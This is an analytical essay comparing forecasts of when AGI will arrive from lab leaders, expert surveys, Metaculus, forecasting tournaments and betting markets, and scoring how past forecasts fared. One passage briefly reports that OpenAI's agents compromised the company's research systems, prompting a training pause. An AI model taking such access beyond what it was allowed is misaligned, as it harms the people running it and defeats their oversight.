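Musk and Amodei, who had named the earliest dates, have moved them later, while Hassabis, who had allowed the most time, has moved his earlier. In 2023 and 2024 the leaders' dates ranged from 2025 to 2033, and they now range from the end of 2026 to 2029. The leaders may be converging because they see the same evidence, or because they hear one another's forecasts.

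### The next deadline

The next important date comes from Anthropic as a company, not just from its chief executive. Longterm Wiki quotes a description of Anthropic as the only AI company with official AGI timelines. Anthropic gave its expectation in March 2025, in advice to the White House on AI policy, but published two versions.

In the announcement on its website, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It cited *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei had said only that powerful AI *could* come as early as 2026. In the formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote more cautiously that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". If powerful AI hasn't arrived by the end of March 2027, only the announcement's prediction will be wrong.

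The submission also makes an unhedged prediction that has attracted less notice: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The deadline for that prediction is 20 January 2029, when President Trump's term ends.

Both documents list the same four properties of powerful AI, which makes this forecast easier to judge than most.

| Property | Progress by December 2026 | What would still have to happen |
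|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines | Solves famous open problems in mathematics | Work of similar quality in most other fields, such as biology and engineering |
| Uses every interface open to a person doing digital work | Agents write code, browse and operate computers | Reliable use of ordinary software of every kind |
| Works alone for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed | Reliable for several hours on tasks with a clear goal | Projects lasting weeks, without people stepping in to correct it |
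| Controls laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections | Can send commands through software | Routine use of such equipment to carry out experiments |

A single system would need all four properties. A model that proves great theorems but can't plan a biology experiment would fail, because mathematics is only one discipline. The third property allows a system to ask questions, as a good employee would, but in the interventions that OpenAI counted, people were steering the agent.

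The forecast doesn't require everything people associate with it. The submission calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" a "useful conceptual framework", and the four properties don't include the millions of fast copies that Amodei described in his essay. A scorer should therefore accept one slow, expensive system that has all four properties.

Anthropic will probably miss the firmer version of its prediction. In June 2026, Amodei implied that powerful AI needed at least another year of scaling, which would put it past March 2027. But in November, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that a group had found the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

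A deliberate slowdown could also delay powerful AI. In September, Amodei called for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). That same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). If the labs slow down, a missed date will be weaker evidence that their leaders misunderstood the technology.

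So far, this excuse would not explain much. In the summer, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents compromised the company's research systems. In August it restricted work on Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Computing power for experiments on Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in a week, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models.

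## What surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets said

Surveys, tournaments and prediction markets have usually put AGI later than lab insiders have. In 2016 and 2017 the gap was more than 35 years. By November 2026 the forecast on the site Metaculus was within about a year of Hassabis's latest range, but a large panel of experts still put AGI roughly 20 years later than he did.

These formal forecasts have a clear advantage over most insider remarks because the organisers write down a question, collect many answers and publish the probabilities. But the dates are less reliable than they look. In the largest survey, a change of wording moved the median by 69 years, and several popular "AGI" questions could resolve "yes" without AGI.

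### Who answered the researcher surveys

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll of experts from 2012 and 2013, which provides a baseline from before OpenAI existed. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The poll used the older, easier definition, which covers only most professions.

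AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since run the best-known series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *FAQ*, the questions have stayed almost identical so that the group can compare results across years.

For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts emailed everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues for AI research. The survey reports 18,459 working email addresses and 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. The organisers offered each respondent $50 and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress.

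The 15% response rate could have biased the results, so the organisers compared the people who answered with those who didn't. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. People with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely, and they expected HLMI sooner than others, so a higher response rate might have made the forecast slightly earlier.

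| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Publication venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. The announcement *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) reported that the median wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six years of that drop were the time between the two surveys.

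The forecast then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and are the most likely reason. The second survey also included researchers from four more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that their answers were similar to those of researchers from the original two.

The 10% dates matter as much as the medians. The first 10% date, 2025, passed without HLMI, as should happen nine times in ten if such forecasts are well calibrated. The 2023 respondents collectively put a 10% chance on HLMI by 2027, four years away, even though HLMI is a harder target than most insiders had in mind.

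### How three answers become one curve

Each person in these surveys gives three pairs of a year and a probability, rather than a single year or a full curve. Half of those asked about HLMI say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

The organisers then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This curve starts at zero today and has a long tail of late dates. In 2023, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. For someone who gave those answers, a gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 16.9 years fits well, with 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50.

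Other answers fit less closely, because a gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and can't always pass through three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows one respondent who gave 90% at 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski also tried more flexible curves, and the combined result barely changed.

The last step matters more. For each future year, the organisers average everyone's probabilities to produce the published curve. If three researchers give HLMI a 1%, 5% and 90% chance by some year, the median is 5% but the average is 32%, although two of the three think it very unlikely.

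The real answers were skewed in the same way. When asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years, respondents gave 18% on average, but the median answer was 10%. A minority who expected HLMI very soon therefore strongly influenced the early part of the published curve, including its 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

Averaging is defensible because the optimists might know something, and a median would ignore how confident they are. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is better. He more firmly recommends showing how much respondents disagree. In his analysis, which covers tasks and jobs together, a quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

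### The wording of the question

Respondents give earlier dates when asked for a number of years than when asked for a probability. When the organisers asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years. When they asked other respondents how likely HLMI was within a given period, the median answers were 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. The organisers assigned people to the two versions at random, so a difference in who answered can't explain the gap.

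The gap between forecasts for tasks and jobs is much larger. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for HLMI, which is about tasks, and 2116 for "full automation of labor", which is about occupations. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

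Sarma and colleagues at RAND say the date is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the organisers told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" in both versions, so this explanation can be right only if respondents ignored the instruction.

The preceding questions are a more plausible cause. Before estimating when all jobs would be automated, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a hard case will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". The HLMI question also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which the jobs question didn't.

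The 2023 survey can therefore support very different headlines.

| Reading of the 2023 answers | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| HLMI, when asked for years | 2040 |
| HLMI, both versions combined | 2047 |
| HLMI, when asked for probabilities | 2057 |
| Tasks and jobs combined, using Adamczewski's median | 2073 |
| Full automation of labor | 2116 |

Adamczewski found that the HLMI figure has received far more coverage than the one for jobs. The claim that "AI researchers expect AGI by 2047" is based on one of the earlier dates. The direction of change is more reliable than any of these dates, since both medians moved earlier between 2022 and 2023.

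### What Metaculus asks

On Metaculus, anyone can submit a forecast and revise it later, and the site combines the forecasts into a community estimate that gives more weight to recent ones. Its two main AGI questions, both from 2020, concern a "weakly general" system and a "general" one. Both require a single system to pass a list of tests, and neither mentions the economy or most kinds of work.

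A tournament in 2022 used a similar list for what it called advanced AI.

| Test | Metaculus, weakly general | Metaculus, general | 2022 tournament, advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Text-based Turing test, in the style of the Loebner Prize | Two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, text, images and audio | Two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Resolve ambiguous pronouns; good score on the maths part of a US college entrance exam | High scores in every subject of a broad academic test | Answer questions well across many fields |
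| Programming | None | Interview-level problems | Interview-level problems |
| Video game | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | None | The same |
| Robotics | None | Assemble a complicated model car | None |

These lists make the questions easier to settle than "is it AGI?", but a system could pass every test and still be unable to do many jobs. A system could also meet Legg's definition of minimal AGI, which excludes physical work, and fail the general question because it can't build the car.

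The forecasts are also partly predictions about whether anyone will run the tests. The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, has not taken place since 2019, and a company with a capable model has little reason to test it on an old Atari game.

Traders have bet on the first mismatch in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* They gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would judge the system that resolves the general question to fall short of AGI. Only seven people had traded, in play money, so this is closer to a small poll than a serious market.

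### How the Metaculus dates moved

Sarma and colleagues say the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus dropped from 50 years to five, but the forecast changed less smoothly than that suggests.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Undated, probably 2024 or early 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
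| Earlier in 2026 | June 2028 | |
| About mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| November 2026 or just after | | April 2030 |

The latest estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* is 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. An older copy of the question, from when it had 1,499 forecasters, shows 4 April 2030. In between, the estimate slipped by three years and then returned to April 2030.

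The ranges are wide. In October 2025 the community gave a 25% chance of a date before October 2028 and a 25% chance of one after June 2045.

The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was once 11 December 2026. By the middle of 2026, the forecasters, like the insiders, had pushed back their near-term date, though by less than a year, to September 2027.

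Kokotajlo also pushed his dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. He and the Metaculus forecasters were probably reacting to the same news, and sometimes to each other. The Metaculus page lists a post by his group among the reasons to expect AGI sooner. In that post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would choose it over the best human research team working without AI. Until then Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

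Sarma and colleagues say that surveys, markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. But these methods aren't independent. Metaculus users read surveys, survey respondents can look at Metaculus, and both groups hear what lab leaders say. The shared movement is still evidence that informed people found recent progress surprising, but it shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

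Manifold's copy of the general question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has the same resolution rules and showed an expected date of 2036, from 23 traders. This differs from the Metaculus date partly because Manifold reports a mean, which a long tail of late dates makes later, while Metaculus reports a median.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Over four months, they made forecasts alone, debated them in teams and revised them, finishing on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) sets out the results for AI.

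| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date for advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range | 2035 to 2120 | 2029 to 2097 | 2029 to 2100 |
| Chance that Nick Bostrom affirms AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| The same by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

The organisers used the opinion of Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2012–13 survey, as a test because AGI is hard to define. Only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered the question about Bostrom.

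The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, couldn't wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to take the exercise seriously, but it may also encourage them to stay near the expected consensus even when they have good reason to depart from it.

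The forecasts here also depended on the question's wording. After the tournament, the organisers asked directly for the chance of AGI by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster said 13%, and the median expert 25%. The same superforecasters had given even odds of advanced AI by 2060, so they evidently thought a system could pass the four tests and still be far from replacing workers.

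The superforecasters' answers weren't fully consistent even on AGI itself. About 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, or by the end of 2072, but only about 26% gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070. The two extra years can't explain much of that gap.

Other forecasters with strong records disagreed sharply. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small team known for winning forecasting competitions, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. It counted an AI as AGI if, in a hostile conversation, the AI could pass for a very capable person with access to experts. That is a different event from Bostrom's affirmation, but the difference in definitions alone can't explain the gap between 31% and 1%.

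Hadshar also compares the tournament with a model by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. With Cotra's 2020 assumptions, the model gave about a 46% chance of this by 2050. The superforecasters disagreed with her inputs as well as her conclusion, and substituting some of their assumptions lowered the model's estimate to about 20%.

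Forecasters with a good record on elections and wars may not be as good at predicting AI several decades ahead. Hadshar says there is little evidence either way. On shorter-term questions since then, Todd found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did.

### LEAP and what its panelists predict

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its dates need careful reading because, on some questions, panelists predict the panel's own later answers.

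The first published results caused confusion for this reason. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outdo any human software engineer and write prize-worthy novels. But the experts had forecast what share of panelists would pick each scenario as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. A reader objected in the comments that the post had misreported the answers.

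A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23%. Another panelist could give the same answer because they see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel would call it rapid. The average answer can't distinguish between these two views.

In spring 2026 LEAP asked its panelists about AGI more directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens.

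The definition was demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It may cost no more than five times as much as a person. (A footnote to the same post describes the bar differently, as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

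| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Majority agrees AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| 25% chance by, if that happens | 2039 | |
| 75% chance by, if that happens | 2065 | |

It is easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that no majority ever agrees this century. Including it gives

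0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or about a 40% chance by 2050. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. That falls halfway between the panel's 50% and 75% points, or in about 2058 if the chance rises evenly. By 2039 the overall chance is 20%. These figures combine the medians of separate answers, so they are only approximate.

The wording probably adds some delay as well, because AGI might exist inside a lab before anyone sells it, and experts might argue for years before most of them agreed.

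Superforecasters have nevertheless become much less sceptical. In late 2022 those in the tournament gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. In 2026 the forecasts of those on the LEAP panel implied about a 40% chance by 2047. The newer definition leaves out physical work, and the two groups aren't identical, but neither change seems large enough to explain why the probability tripled even though the deadline was 23 years earlier.

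People who choose to take a survey about AI progress can give much earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast for HLMI was 2030 among participants in its survey for 2025. That figure isn't comparable with AI Impacts' 2047, because the participants were volunteers and the group defined HLMI as AI better than humans at every *cognitive* task.

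### Markets on an announcement

Kalshi and Polymarket, exchanges where people bet real money, have listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce by a given date that it has achieved AGI. If a "yes" contract pays a dollar when the company makes the announcement and sells for 13 cents, traders are treating the chance as about 13%.

That is not the chance of AGI. It combines the chance that AGI arrives and OpenAI says so with the chance that OpenAI says so anyway. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by the deadline. If it does, there is a 70% chance of an announcement, and if it doesn't, there is still a 10% chance of one. Then

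P(announcement) = 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.13

The price would be more than twice the probability of AGI, and false alarms would account for nearly three-quarters of the price. The price could also be too low, because another laboratory might reach AGI first or OpenAI might not announce it.

Altman's and Brockman's half-declarations of AGI in 2026 showed how awkward such a contract can be. Traders had to predict both how executives would word their statements and how the exchange would interpret that wording.

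### Formal and insider dates side by side

The table pairs each formal forecast with insider dates from the same or nearest year. Dates are for a 50% chance unless marked otherwise. The table includes two smaller surveys of AI experts that Hadshar lists, by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in 2018 and Zhang and colleagues in 2019.

| Year | Formal forecasts | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | AI Impacts, HLMI: 2061 | Sutskever: 2023 to 2025 at the earliest |
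| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues, roughly HLMI: 2068 | Brockman: "can" happen by January 2028 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues, roughly HLMI: 2060 | OpenAI staff vote: about 2035 |
| 2020 | Cotra, transformative AI: 2050 | Irpan: 2045 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts, HLMI: 2060; superforecasters, advanced AI: 2060; Metaculus, general AI: 2040 | Altman in 2021, from an attendee's notes: early 2030s |
| 2023 | AI Impacts, HLMI: 2047; full automation: 2116 | Legg: 2028; Hassabis: maybe by 2033; Kokotajlo, remote jobs: 2027 |
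| 2024 | Metaculus, general AI: about 2030 (reading may be from early 2025) | Musk: around the end of 2025; Altman: come and gone by November 2029; Irpan: 2045 |
| 2025 | Metaculus, general AI: 2033 | Legg: 2028; Anthropic: late 2026 or early 2027 |
| 2026 | LEAP experts: 2050, if it happens by 2100; Metaculus, general AI: April 2030 | Hassabis: late 2028 to late 2029; Legg: 65% before 2028; Altman, as reported: end of 2026 |

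Metaculus's forecast has moved most of the way towards the insiders' predictions. In 2022 its date for general AI was about a decade later than the one in the notes on Altman, and it is now close to Hassabis's. The expert panels' forecasts have moved less. Zhang and colleagues' date was 25 years later than the one from the OpenAI staff vote, and LEAP's is still about 21 years later than Hassabis's range.

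Insiders didn't always predict earlier dates than outsiders. Irpan's date of 2045 was later than the Metaculus estimate in both 2022 and 2024. He is a researcher at Google, and his forecast looks more like the survey respondents' than lab executives'. AI Impacts' respondents also include lab employees, so part of the gap in forecasts may be between executives and researchers rather than between insiders and outsiders.

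Another part of the gap comes from comparing an earliest date with a median. Amodei's "as early as 2026" was only an earliest date, so the matching figure from the 2023 survey is its 10% date, 2027, rather than its median, 2047.

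## How insiders and formal forecasters compare when both are scored

No one can yet measure how well calibrated AGI forecasts are, because AGI hasn't happened. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters who do well on short, precise questions, such as whether AI will score above 90% on a given test, may do badly on a vague question about the distant future.

The AGI deadlines that have passed can't settle whether insiders or formal forecasters are more accurate, because only the earliest dates have been tested. Predictions of AGI by 2025 have failed, but a survey median of 2047 can be proved too late only if AGI arrives before then. Until AGI arrives, the sceptics will therefore have the better record.

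In 2015 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive. Sarma and colleagues quote their finding that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". The study is too old to show whether lab insiders do better than other people, but it suggests that expertise in AI was not, by itself, a reason to trust someone's predicted date.

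The resemblance to failed predictions is also a reason to be wary of how people choose dates. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes "Platt's law", the observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. That is soon enough to interest an audience and late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired. But earlier failures don't show that the next prediction will fail, since a correct prediction would also come after many wrong ones.

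Smaller milestones provide a better comparison because many of them have resolved, but there is still little evidence about insiders. They rarely give probabilities for the questions used in surveys and tournaments, and most of the "experts" in those exercises aren't lab leaders.

### The 2022 tournament's first results

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' forecasts with the outcomes. The table shows the probabilities participants gave in October 2022 to the outcomes that occurred on four AI questions.

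| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On the olympiad question, the Brier score (where 1 is the worst possible) was 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. Those scores are close, even though the experts had thought the result nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had.

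Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons, energy and climate, experts answering in their own field were only about as accurate as superforecasters. Experts also expected faster progress in green technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters' median was 32 times the true figure and the experts' was 60 times.

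Experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI did progress quickly. Lab insiders could have the same tendency. The same wave of improvement in language models also drove all four AI results, so they aren't separate tests.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming nothing changes or extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a good reason to prefer a panel to any one person's remark.

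### What AI researchers expected, and when it happened

The 2016 survey of AI researchers asked about 32 specific milestones as well as human-level AI. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 and found that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The only result outside the researchers' 90% range was that AI still couldn't beat the best humans at the video game *Angry Birds*.

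Despite that balance, the early and late tasks were of different kinds. The researchers had expected all six early ones, which included transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs, to arrive in 2026. Folding laundry was among the late ones.

The researchers who answered in 2022 did much worse. Nine milestones came early, eight of them outside the 90% range. None came late, but none could have by 2023, because every median date in the survey was 2024 or later. ChatGPT achieved five milestones about three months after the survey closed, and respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that AI would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, but it had already reached that level in 2019.

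Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable for a problem of that difficulty, regardless of the year. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between what a fixed date and a fixed wait would produce. If he is right, the 2016 group's accuracy was partly luck.

The survey forecasts can be compared directly with an insider's prediction on one milestone. Respondents estimated when AI would prove new theorems as hard as those in top mathematics journals, and Sutskever predicted in 2017 that AI would solve a long-standing unproven theorem. The wording differs, but the unit distance result of May 2026 is a fair test of both.

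| Forecast | Expected date | Predicted wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | 2066 | 50 years | 10 years |
| Sutskever, July 2017 | July 2020 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Researchers, 2022 | 2037 | 15 years | 4 years |

Sutskever's forecast was about six years too early, and the 2016 researchers' forecast was about 40 years too late. Their errors are closer when measured as ratios, with his forecast off by a factor of three and theirs by a factor of five. His robotics forecast in the same email was less accurate.

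In December 2024, researchers still greatly underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. Todd cites a survey of more than 1,000 of them whose median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a 60% forecast that AI would solve one, or help to, by 2040. AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. He names Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted it. Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

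### Forecasts for 2025

The best test of recent short-range forecasting is a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran around the start of 2025. Most of the 421 participants found it through social media or a newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, but Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, describes them as fairly junior. Some also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

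| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
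| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

People's forecasts for the five benchmarks were well calibrated. On average, about 81% of their 80% ranges contained the outcome. They were far too confident about revenue.

They also did poorly when estimating the chance that OpenAI's risk ratings for its models would rise. The median estimates were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the score from answering 50% every time.

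The FrontierMath result also depended on when people answered, and a few weeks of news made more difference than most kinds of expertise could. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24% by the company's own measurement. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 from earlier participants. Forecasts made after the announcement were slightly too high.

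Epoch AI also compared participants who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. The benchmark results are therefore weak evidence that HLMI will arrive by 2030, the forecasters' median date. The AI Futures Project noted that a naive reading would put HLMI on track for that date, since the forecasters were about right on benchmarks. The two groups may agree about test scores but disagree about how much a high score matters.

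People who study AI forecasting closely took the top places, with Cotra third. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, came 41st of 413. No comparable ranking exists for people who run AI labs.

### Forecasts for 2026

In late 2025, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, asked for forecasts of the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

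Five years of expected progress therefore took about a month, but the test had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems in total. Todd's figure for the end of 2025 is 53%, which would be only three more correct answers than GPT-5.2's five. The experts expected progress to be too slow, but so few problems can't show by how many years.

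The error was smaller on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

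Even Cotra, a highly ranked forecaster, underestimated how fast AI would improve. In January 2026 she predicted that by December AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. By March the estimated length of task AI could complete at that rate had risen from about five hours to about 12, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she concluded that her forecast was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She was judging the trend early, since 12 hours was only half of what she had predicted.

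FrontierMath has a different measurement problem. Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, and the score had reached 94% by September. But *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June, so the later scores aren't strictly comparable with the forecast. Todd's forecast was still too low, because models had passed 40% before the correction.

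### Todd's ranking of the groups

In October 2026 Todd compared how well the forecasts of superforecasters, AI experts and company leaders had done over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts had underestimated it less, and he thought company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He wrote that someone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well, which corresponds to a delay ratio between 1 and 3.

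Todd chose the forecasts himself. For superforecasters and experts, he relied heavily on LEAP, which publishes numerical forecasts on fixed questions. Company leaders make loose public statements, so his figure for them is a rule of thumb rather than a score. It fits their 2025 forecasts about AI at work when judged by what happened inside their own companies, but less well for the wider economy, where Amodei's forecast about AI-written code had not clearly come true after 18 months.

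AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reaches a harsher verdict using a different selection, what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five had settled, and only the forecast of an olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses included forecasts by Amodei, Altman and Musk. The site is anonymous and has only 11 entries. Its method also differs from Todd's. It marks each forecast right or wrong at the deadline, so an event that arrives a month late is a miss, while Todd would count the forecast as nearly right.

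Todd also has a stake in the answer, because the finding that almost everyone underestimated AI helps vindicate his March 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*. The article argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of believing company hype. One reader objected that he had opened with the views of chief executives, who have strong motives to give short timelines. Todd does report his own errors, though, including some overestimates. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

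His ordering of superforecasters and experts matches the tournament's AI results but may already be out of date. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median expert said 2030.

A deeper objection to scoring people on benchmarks is that benchmarks may overstate the length of tasks AI completes in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts of task length with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times those AI was completing at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. For the *AI 2027* scenario, both ratios were above 110.

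Kokotajlo's group reached a much more favorable result for the same scenario. It had put progress in 2025 at 65% of the predicted pace, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this to between 70% and 90%. Both assessments can be correct because the group averaged many measures and Naam looked at one. But if Naam's comparison is sound, forecasters who underestimated progress on test scores may have been more accurate about useful work.

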